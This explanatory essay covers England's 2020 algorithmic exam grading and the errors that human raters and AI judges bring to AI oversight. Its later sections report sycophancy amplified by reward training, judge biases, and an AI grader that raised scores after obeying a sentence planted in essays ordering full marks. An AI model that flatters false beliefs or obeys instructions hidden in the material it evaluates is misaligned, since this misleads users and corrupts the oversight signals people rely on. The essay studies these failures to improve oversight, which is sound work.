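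People and models often each have information that the other lacks. Grove and Meehl criticize the advice to "use both" because a dental school can't both admit and reject an applicant when its committee and formula disagree. But the school can include the committee's rating as a factor in the formula. Past results then determine how much the rating counts, so the school has a rule for settling disagreements before it considers any particular applicant.

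## What happened when England graded students by algorithm in 2020?

In 2020 England's exam boards combined teachers' rankings of students with a statistical prediction of each school's results. The method kept national results close to those of earlier years, but the government abandoned it within days because students and their families would not accept the grades.

The government had cancelled that summer's exams on 18 March because of the coronavirus. It told Ofqual to keep grades in a similar pattern to those of previous years. Schools then sent the exam boards a centre assessment grade for every student in every subject, along with the student's rank among everyone taking the subject at the school.

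Ofqual expected teachers to be as optimistic as usual. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual's interim report on the procedure, explains why Ofqual rejected two simpler corrections. Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would not have corrected for differences in optimism between schools. Predicting each student's grade from their own GCSE results would have relied on a correlation of only 0.57 to 0.71, weaker than that for teachers' estimates. Ofqual did not think this was strong enough to justify overruling a teacher about which of two students was better.

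Ofqual therefore used past results to decide how many of each grade a school received, and the teachers' ranking to decide which students got them.

### How a class of 20 got its grades

For each grade k, the exam boards calculated the share of a school's students who should get that grade or a higher one:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here c is the share of the school's students who got grade k or higher over the previous three years. The boards also used national data to predict grades from GCSE results, and p is the prediction for the school's past students and q for this year's. If this year's students have better GCSE results than past students, q is larger than p and the school receives more high grades. The last term, r, is the share of students whose GCSE results the boards could find, using either this year's share or the past share, whichever is lower. It reduces the adjustment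 when records are missing.

A hypothetical school has entered 60 students over three years, and none of them got an A*. It has 20 students this year. The exam boards have GCSE results for 18 of them and for at least as large a share of the past students, so r is 0.9. This year's class is like the earlier ones, except that a student with GCSE results in the top tenth nationally replaces a middling student.

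In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of students with GCSE results in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.2% of those just below the middle. Spread over 18 students, that difference raises the predicted share of A*s by 2.0 percentage points, or 1.8 after multiplying by r. The same calculation gives these results for the other grades.

| Grade | Past share at this grade or above (c) | Adjustment, in points | New share (P) | Ranks that get this grade |
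|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | None |
| A | 10% | +3.7 | 13.7% | 1–3 |
| B | 30% | +3.9 | 33.9% | 4–7 |
| C | 60% | +2.7 | 62.7% | 8–13 |
| D | 80% | +1.1 | 81.1% | 14–16 |
| E | 95% | +0.2 | 95.2% | 17–19 |
| U (fail) | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The boards subtracted 0.5 from a student's rank, divided by the size of the class, and awarded the highest grade whose share was at least that large. For the top student in a class of 20, this gives 0.5/20, or 2.5%. The share for an A* is 1.8%, so the top student gets an A.

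The teacher's certainty that this student deserved an A* makes no difference. For a class of this size, the boards used only the teacher's ranking, which does not show how far the first student is ahead of the second. Similarly, because three of the school's 60 past students failed, the procedure fails the last-ranked of this year's 20, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass. Steven Proud, an economist at the University of Bristol, criticises both features in an article for the Economics Observatory.

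The top student's GCSEs help other students in the class. Without the adjustment, the students ranked 3rd, 7th and 13th would each have got one grade lower, while the top student would have got an A either way. Proud points out that, conversely, a student who was ill during their GCSEs could lower the grades available to everyone else in the class.

One more step could have raised the top student's grade to an A*. The boards gave each student a mark that reflected their position within their grade, then moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring the totals for each subject into line with a national prediction. In this example, the top student has a mark of about 594 and an A* starts at 600, so lowering the boundary slightly would be enough. The last-placed student has a mark of about 52 and a pass starts at 100, so a small adjustment would not help.

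### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a very small class, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when numbers were low. The public discussion often described this as a rule for classes of fewer than 15, but the measure was an average of the number of students this year and the total over the previous years:

$$H = \frac{2}{1/n_{\text{now}} + 1/n_{\text{past}}}$$

If H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the boards used the statistical distribution alone. Between those limits, they blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10.

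If a school enters the same number of students every year and has three years of results, H is 1.5 times the class size. At such a school, a class of 3 therefore kept its teachers' grades, a class of 6 got a blend in which the teachers' grades counted for 60%, and a class of 10 got grades based on the statistical distribution. A school with no past results in the subject kept its teachers' grades regardless of class size.

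Teachers' grades were generally higher than the ones the boards calculated, so students in small groups gained. The effect was largest in subjects that few students take. About 72% of the schools entering students for Latin had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of Latin students with an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In maths, where only 9% of schools had groups that small, the difference was 0.4 points.

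Private schools also gained, because they tend to have small classes. Proud reports that in 2019 they entered an average of 64 students for A levels, compared with 685 at sixth form colleges. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth form and further education colleges. But private schools started from a much higher level, so their gain was about 11% of their 2019 share, close to the gain of about 10% at comprehensives. The colleges gained between 1% and 2%, which makes large colleges, rather than state schools in general, the clearest losers.

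Ofqual knew before results day that the rule would have this kind of effect. It could have kept the national totals down by lowering grades in larger groups, but decided that students in those groups should not get lower grades because of generous grades elsewhere. In Ofqual's simulations, where teachers raised 30% of students by a grade, the rule added about 0.9 percentage points to the national share of A levels at A or above. The actual rise in 2020 was 2.4 percentage points, although other decisions in students' favour also contributed.

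### The results and the test behind them

The exam boards released the calculated A-level grades on 13 August. The table compares them with the previous year's results and with the grades teachers had submitted.

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
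| C or above | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's for 39.1% of entries and higher for 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.3% of entries fell by two grades and 0.2%, or about 1,400, fell by three or more. A student could lose a university place over a reduction of even one grade.

Ofqual had reason to think the procedure was accurate. It had tested 11 versions by predicting 2019 results from earlier years' results. In 51 of the 55 A levels tested, the version it chose placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result. That figure excludes schools with fewer than 10 students in a subject.

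However, teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual marks in the 2019 exams. The test therefore assumed that teachers would put their students in exactly the right order, and measured how well Ofqual could predict the number of each grade at a school. The interim report states this assumption in its technical sections, but the executive summary gives the 51 out of 55 figure without it.

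A procedure that predicts the number of each grade perfectly will get every student's grade right if it is given the true order of the students. If it is instead given a ranking that correlates at 0.85 with the true order, the top of the range Ofqual cites for teachers' estimates, a rough calculation suggests that only about 46% of students will get exactly the right grade and about 93% will be within one grade. The calculation assumes that both orders come from scores that follow bell curves and that the grades have the same spread as the 2019 results.

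The published result is therefore a best case. It also counts how many grades were within one grade of the correct one, and that share could exceed 90% even if more than half of the grades were wrong. Ofqual described the procedure's accuracy as broadly comparable to the consistency of exam marking, but the test gave the procedure the correct order of the students, which examiners do not have when they start marking.

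Ofqual could have tested its algorithm more fairly by collecting rankings from some teachers before an earlier exam. For the same reason, a developer who plans to combine human rankings with a model's scores should test the combination on rankings from real raters, including their mistakes.

### Withdrawal

The procedure lasted only a few days after the results came out. Scotland had already changed its policy after a similar outcry, and the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, responded by promising that students in England could appeal using their mock exam results. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020) includes an account by Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, of what followed. He said Ofqual doubted the plan because mock exams varied so much, but published rules for the appeals on Saturday 15 August. According to Taylor,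 Williamson telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took the rules down.

By then, Ofqual thought the appeals would give 85% to 90% of students their teachers' grades anyway, but a small number without suitable mock results would miss out. On the Sunday evening, it decided that the only orderly solution was to use teachers' grades for everyone. Under the final rule, each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned.

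The change came too late for some students. Proud notes that popular university courses may already have been full, and that some universities offered students incentives to wait until 2021, which left fewer places for that year's applicants.

Taking the higher of two grades also prevents their errors from cancelling out. If either grade is too high, the student's final grade will be too high. The rule protects students from a calculated grade that is too low, but it does not correct any of the teachers' optimism.

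### What the evaluations found

The final grades were about half a grade higher than in previous years at both GCSE and A level, according to Stratton and colleagues, but the relationships between grades and students' backgrounds changed very little. At A level, all the student and school characteristics in the analysis, apart from students' earlier results, explained less than 1% of the variation in grades.

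Boys had previously done slightly better than girls at A level after controlling for other characteristics, and that gap narrowed slightly. Students in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others, perhaps because their grades had more room to rise. Private schools and subjects with a lot of coursework also gained slightly more.

Whittaker (2020) reports in *Exams 2020* that Ofqual found neither the calculated grades nor the final grades to be systematically biased against disadvantaged students. The final grades differed only slightly from earlier patterns, and the calculated grades would have followed those patterns even more closely.

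Both results are weaker evidence about accuracy than they may seem. The boards based the calculated grades on each school's past results, so we would expect those grades to reproduce past differences between groups even if individual students got the wrong grades. That explanation applies less easily to the teachers' grades, which mostly followed past patterns even though teachers were free to depart from them. But nobody sat the cancelled exams, so Stratton and colleagues could not check whether any individual grade was correct.

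The comparison also depends on the baseline. At the Education Committee's hearing, its chair, Robert Halfon, pointed out that the procedure had lowered the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for poorer students, but only 8.3 points for better-off ones. Ofqual replied that the grades students ended up with mattered more than the size of the reduction, and that the gaps between groups were similar to those of earlier years. Both statements can be true, because if teachers were more generous to poorer students, removing that generosity would lower those students' grades by more. Whittaker reports that the share of A and A* grades, by contrast, fell less for poorer students than for better-off ones.

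The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), treats the 2020 grades as a case where the bias lay in the algorithm itself and not only in its data. Another of her examples is a group of Toronto-area school boards that assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards ran short of teachers, and the children at the end of the alphabet, many of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order is usually harmless, but here it disadvantaged one group.

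Ofqual's small-group rule did not mention private schools, and there was a sound statistical reason for it, but it favoured them because their classes were small. Ofqual replies that the right comparison is with the teachers' grades, which would have given private schools a larger advantage. That is a good reason to prefer the procedure to unadjusted grades, but it does not show that the small-group rule was fair to students at large colleges.

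### Fair on average, unfair to individuals

Critics' most serious objection was that a procedure could give a school the right number of each grade and still treat individual students unfairly. Taylor gave MPs an example. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of getting an A, so they can all reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B, so the procedure would also give about 200 of them a B.

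Nobody can know which 200 would have had the bad day. If the boards give everyone an A, they make 200 mistakes. If they instead choose 200 students at random for a B, 160 of those students would really have got an A, and 160 of the 800 who keep their A would have got a B. The national total is now right, but the number of mistakes has risen from 200 to 320.

Teachers' rankings can improve on a random choice. But marking down 200 students would produce fewer mistakes than giving everyone an A only if at least half of those 200 would have missed the grade. Rankings might achieve that if students' chances of an A differed widely, but not if every student has the same chance, as in Taylor's example.

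Ofqual had good reasons to care about the totals. If every student with an 80% chance of an A gets one, an A no longer means what it did the year before, and students from other years who compete for the same places lose out. The exam disappoints as many students as the procedure does, and chance plays a part in both.

Unlike the algorithm, an exam lets students influence their result. Ofqual (2020) concluded in a written statement to the committee that the public would not trust any process that denied students a chance to show what they could do. The autumn exams were supposed to provide that chance, but universities did not guarantee to hold places for students who took them, so it came too late for many.

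Strong students at schools with weak past results had a more specific complaint, because the procedure was likely to grade them too low. Ofqual estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades and said that it could not determine in advance which ones to change. It had planned to rely on appeals. Taylor told MPs that the data did contain a clue, since a school whose grades were generally realistic might have submitted one grade far above the rest. Ofqual had been working on a way for exam boards to tell such students on results day that they had a good case. David Johnston, an MP on the committee, objected that even a successful appeal would not have spared them the distress of receiving the wrong grade.

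The 0.2% figure also covers only this kind of error. It excludes students whom teachers ranked slightly too low, and students like those in Taylor's example who lost a grade so that the total would come out right. Those errors are much harder to count, and an appeal based on unusual circumstances would not correct them.

When Ofqual consulted on its aims for adjusting the grades, 89% of respondents agreed with them. Public support fell once people saw their own results. Ofqual later concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, and pointed out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn their procedures.

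The other countries' experience is weaker evidence than it seems. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four countries had used similar ideas, combining teachers' grades and rankings with past results. Their failures suggest that the public would not accept this kind of procedure, but none of the four tried a very different one, such as a short exam at school. Ofqual's first recommendation, in March, had been to hold the exams with social distancing.

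## What errors do human raters and AI judges bring to AI oversight?

Human raters and AI judges share many errors, including a preference for answers that agree with the user. These shared errors do the most harm in AI oversight because averaging more judgments does not remove them and training can amplify them.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Human raters seem to encourage sycophancy, which means favouring answers that agree with the user over answers that are true or better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an earlier study in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. Agreement may feel more supportive to raters, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this shared error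 matters most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

In an idealised version of training on a reward model, each answer's probability changes by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of training. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting point means a larger β. The symbol ∝ means that the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

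Now take a question that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}] > \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}]$$

Both averages are over the answers the model gave before training. When training is gentle, the condition simplifies, and agreement grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

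Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model can only agree or correct the user. Before training, it agrees 20% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula gives that answer a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β).

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree |
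|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The reward model in this example has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, so a better fit would not help. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, training at a strength of 10 would have cut agreement to about 3%. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the original preferences and the same strength, a model that started out agreeing once in 1,000 answers would end up agreeing only about 7 times in 1,000.

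When there are many possible answers, it isn't enough to ask whether raters usually prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues instead compare every agreeing answer with every correcting one and average the log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. Because B averages log-odds, it gives extra weight to one-sided comparisons. For example, an agreeing answer might win 60% of the time against each of nine dull corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, so the corrections receive the higher average reward.

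Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per question grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

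One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.20 would hold agreement at 20%. But the developer needs to detect such answers reliably, and endorsement can be subtle. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### When experts disagree

Averaging several raters works well when their errors are random, but less well when they disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute practice session with a shared scoring guide, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy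 and correctness.

Only about 27% of the variation in the three psychiatrists' individual scores reflected differences between the answers. Averaging their scores raises that figure to about 53%, and by the same formula, averaging ten psychiatrists' scores would raise it to 79%. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer could be most dangerous, and least on answers about ADHD.

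Some of the disagreement was a difference in strictness. One psychiatrist's average score was 4.19 and another's was 3.64. A developer could remove a constant gap like that by subtracting each rater's average. But the psychiatrists also had different standards, most clearly when they scored how well an answer stated an AI's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

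These two psychiatrists' average scores on that quality were 2.1 and 3.8. The midpoint, about 3, follows neither standard. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of each kind the developer hired. It would be better to ask raters whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. Raters could probably agree on these factual questions, and the developer would then have to decide openly which the system should do.

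Interviews are imperfect evidence of why raters disagree, since raters may describe their reasoning as tidier than it was. Having each rater score some answers twice, without seeing the first score, is a useful check. Noise will change a rater's own scores from one round to the next, while a settled difference in standards between raters will show up both times.

### Labels made with AI help

Human labels are less useful as a check on AI when the labellers have already seen an AI's suggestion. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes a shift from people writing labels to checking ones that a model has proposed. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

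Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that the apparent benefit of AI help can depend on who defines the correct label. They asked 51 Hungarian school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without, 28 days apart. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the assistant had learned from that collection's labels. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the assistant would match those labels on 70% of them.

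The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% as measured against the public labels. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels or the assistant's verdicts, and decided that 23 of the 50 were too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%. That gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, although two other tests detected a small improvement. Most of the 27 clear cases showed osteoarthritis, so a student who diagnosed it every time would have scored 77.8%.

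Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline X-rays, where the radiologists could not settle on a diagnosis. Measured against the public labels, seeing the assistant's verdict raised students' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on those images and by 2.5 points on the clear ones. But on the borderline images, the assistant had moved students toward the conventions of the collection it learned from, and the scoring counted this as accuracy.

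The radiologists' verdicts are also fallible. Before the radiologists discussed the cases, their agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study therefore shows that the measured benefit was unstable, but not which set of labels was closer to the truth.

A developer could create the same illusion by showing raters an AI judge's verdicts and then using the raters' labels to test that judge. Suppose raters working alone would agree with the judge on 70 of 100 answers. If they switch to its verdict on 10 more after seeing it, agreement rises to 80% even though the judge is no better. Baltay and colleagues recorded each student's diagnosis before the assistant's verdict appeared. Developers can likewise record raters' labels before showing them the judge's verdicts, and test the judge only on those labels.

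### What sways an AI judge

AI judges can respond to features of an answer that have nothing to do with its quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for 12 such biases. They started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one, and changed each pair so that an irrelevant feature favoured the worse answer. To test the effect of authority, for example, they added citations to the worse answer and removed them from the better one. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

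| Correct verdicts that became wrong | Length | Authority | Position | Sycophancy | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 28% | 53% | 40% | 16% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 6% | 9% | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 4% | – | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38% | 6% | – | 20% | 33% | 39% |

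The last two rows show reward models, which score each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect them. Both were right about 83% of the time on the original pairs, but across all the biases tested, the changes misled one about twice as often as the other.

The percentages exaggerate the bias of the better judges, because an inconsistent judge sometimes changes its verdict for no reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, a net loss of about 22 points.

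The gender and race results need particular care because Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a woman" only to the start of the better answer. A judge might mark that answer down because the statement is irrelevant, whatever identity it mentions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) controlled for this in their own tests by also describing the writer as a software engineer. They also sent each original question twice to subtract the verdicts that change by chance.

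Newer AI judges largely no longer show two of the best-known biases, which are favoring an answer for its position and favoring it for its length. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, found almost no bias toward longer answers in any of them. However, a low figure for length bias can hide a bias against long answers, because a judge with that bias will get a perfect score if the test pads only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well.

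Cheaper judges may bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, but all eight changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Models with well-calibrated probabilities were still biased.

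Warning an AI judge about a bias in its instructions can make its verdicts more accurate. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), telling a version of Google's Gemma 4 about authority bias raised its accuracy on a test of that bias from 51% to 75%. Having the model criticise its own first verdict for length bias raised its accuracy on that test from 76% to 92%. But a developer can only warn a judge about biases that somebody has already identified.

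### Marking essays

School essays allow a more direct comparison with human judgment and show that a warning does not always work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then made three versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10 with explicit instructions to ignore writing style.

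Llama still deducted an average of 1.9 points from essays for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, while Qwen deducted 1.2 and 0.9. The models deducted little or nothing in most of the maths and programming tests, where a model can check the answer more easily.

The essay result is harder to interpret than the maths result. An equation has the same solution in slang, but a casual rewrite may make an essay's argument less clear, and clarity is part of an essay's quality. The test also used only 20 essay questions and older models. It compared each model's scores with its scores for the polished version, so it does not show whether teachers would have been fairer.

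*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with people on 1,545 essays from a national trial exam in Estonia, each marked by two human graders. Graders gave up to 3 points in each of nine categories, for a maximum of 27. The table shows how far each model's total was from the average of the two human totals.

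| Year group and model | Average offset | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th grade, o4-mini | 0.0 | 2.7 | 68% |
| 9th grade, GPT-4o | +0.5 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 9th grade, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.7 | 4.2 | 46% |
| 12th grade, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.7 | 3.4 | 55% |
| 12th grade, GPT-4.1 | +4.7 | 5.0 | 36% |

Much of the error in the weaker results was an offset, meaning a consistent shift in the marks. GPT-4.1's average error was barely larger than the average amount by which it overmarked, so almost all of its mistakes must have been in the students' favour. Telling it to mark more harshly reduced the offset only from 4.7 to 4.3 points. Subtracting the offset from its marks would work better, if human marks are available to estimate it.

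In some categories, such as vocabulary, the models' errors were about as large as the human graders' own distance from their average. This comparison understates the models' accuracy, because each human grader's mark is part of the average and pulls the average toward it. Suppose two human graders and a model are equally accurate, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each human's distance from the human average will have a standard deviation of 2/√2, or about 1.4 points. The model's will be 2 × √1.5, or about 2.4 points, so the model will seem about 70% worse than the humans even though it is just as accurate.

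The "human range" is an easier standard for the models to meet. Karjus and colleagues set the bottom of the range by adding up the lower of the two human marks in every category, and the top by adding up the higher marks. Two graders who disagree about many categories can therefore produce a wide range even if their totals are the same, and a model is then more likely to fall inside it.

Human grading in the real exam is far from perfect. The exam board orders a third review when two graders' totals differ by more than 30%, which happened for 5.5% of 12th-grade essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Just over half of the 165 appeals in those two years raised the mark, although students presumably appeal when they have reason to expect a higher one.

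AI graders can also obey instructions written into the essays they mark, a mistake a human grader would be very unlikely to make. When the researchers added a sentence to each of 100 essays ordering the grader to give full marks, GPT-4.1's scores rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mark 20 essays it had written itself, and it gave 19 of them full marks. The essays may have been excellent, or the model may favour its own style, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

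### Principles that a judge does not follow

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove sycophancy from the oversight signal. Shapira and colleagues suggest that written rules or supervision by models might avoid passing on raters' biases, but *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this failed. The researchers used Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how the models should behave, to write 329 scoring criteria. Three open models then ranked answers according to the constitution, and the researchers fitted a reward to each model's rankings, using the 89 criteria most relevant to their tests. Each reward was a weighted sum of the scores on these criteria, so the weights showed which behaviours the model's rankings favoured.

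The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy's weight should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B and close to zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B. A reward based on Gemma's judgments would therefore have encouraged behaviour that Gemma's instructions discouraged. The sycophantic answers may also have had some other quality that led Gemma to prefer them and that the 89 scores missed, but training on that reward would still favour sycophancy. The other two models' results show that this fault is not inevitable.

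The researchers scored sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the model's answer changed with it. Once they could see the weight for sycophancy, they could turn it into a penalty. Models trained with the penalty were less likely to praise a poem or a mathematical solution just because the user said they liked it. An ordinary reward model has no separate weight for sycophancy that a developer could inspect or change.

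Gaebler and colleagues also added gender stereotypes to a set of labels to see how they would affect the trained models. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the models' job recommendations and even their film recommendations. Rewards based on the written criteria passed on much less. One of the criteria recorded whether the model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which sex benefited, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype.

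### Why a panel of judges is weaker than it looks

Developers often combine several AI judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

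The first term in the numerator comes from each judge's own variance, and the second comes from the errors that pairs of judges share. The quantity n_eff is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. If ρ is 0, n_eff equals k, so every new judge helps. If ρ is positive, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (n_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise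 n_eff above about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel only 77.7%, because weaker judges that made the same mistakes outvoted it. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the first set, but they were wrong about 29 of them.

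Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable opinions. A third of the sentence pairs came from those that had most divided the 100 people, and a model that sides with a large minority counts as wrong. When Kohli applied the same formula to people, n_eff was between 4.0 and 5.8, so human errors overlapped less than the models' did. But the standard was the majority opinion of people from the same group, which probably favours human judges.

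Similar results hold for preference judgments, which are closer to what AI developers use. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and 2.9 to 3.4 on two other datasets. Mixing different models helps a little, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their training seed. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tend to mislead both typed decision models and ordinary language models.

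Human raters may share errors for reasons unrelated to the answers they rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may all start to reward the same things. The effects of stress would tend to average out if they varied between raters, but if stress pushed most raters in the same direction, the reward model would learn the shift as though it were a preference. This is still a hypothesis, but the argument applies to anything raters have in common, including their instructions.

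A constant offset does not affect n_eff, because adding the same number to every error leaves the correlations unchanged. If two graders are equally generous but their errors are otherwise unrelated, they still count as two fully independent judges, even though averaging their marks does not remove the generosity.

### Finding errors without the right answers

A developer can find some errors without knowing the right answers, by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. Swapping the order of two answers tests for position bias, and changing the user's stated opinion tests for sycophancy. This method is much less useful when the changed feature might legitimately matter, as writing style does in an essay. It also cannot reveal a false belief that leads a judge to the same wrong verdict every time. Finding such a belief requires an outside standard,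 such as an exam result, a computer-checked proof or an expert who does not share it.

| Error | Who shows it | Does averaging remove it? | Can a developer detect it without an outside standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Human raters and AI judges | Yes | Yes, by asking for the same judgment twice |
| Generosity or strictness | Human raters and AI judges | Only the part that differs between judges | Only the part that differs between judges |
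| Different ideas of a good answer | Human experts | No, it produces a compromise | Yes, by asking for reasons and repeating some cases |
| Sycophancy | Human raters, reward models and some AI judges | Not if most judges share it | Mostly, by changing the user's stated opinion |
| Position bias | Older and cheaper AI judges | Yes, if each judge sees both orders | Yes, by swapping the answers |
| Bias from length, style or citations | AI judges, to varying degrees | Not if most judges share it | Partly, by rewriting the same content |
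| Group bias | Some teachers, AI judges and reward models | Not if most judges share it | Partly, by changing only the stated identity |
| Copying an AI's verdict | People who see the verdict before deciding | No, if they all see the same verdict | Yes, by recording their judgment before and after |
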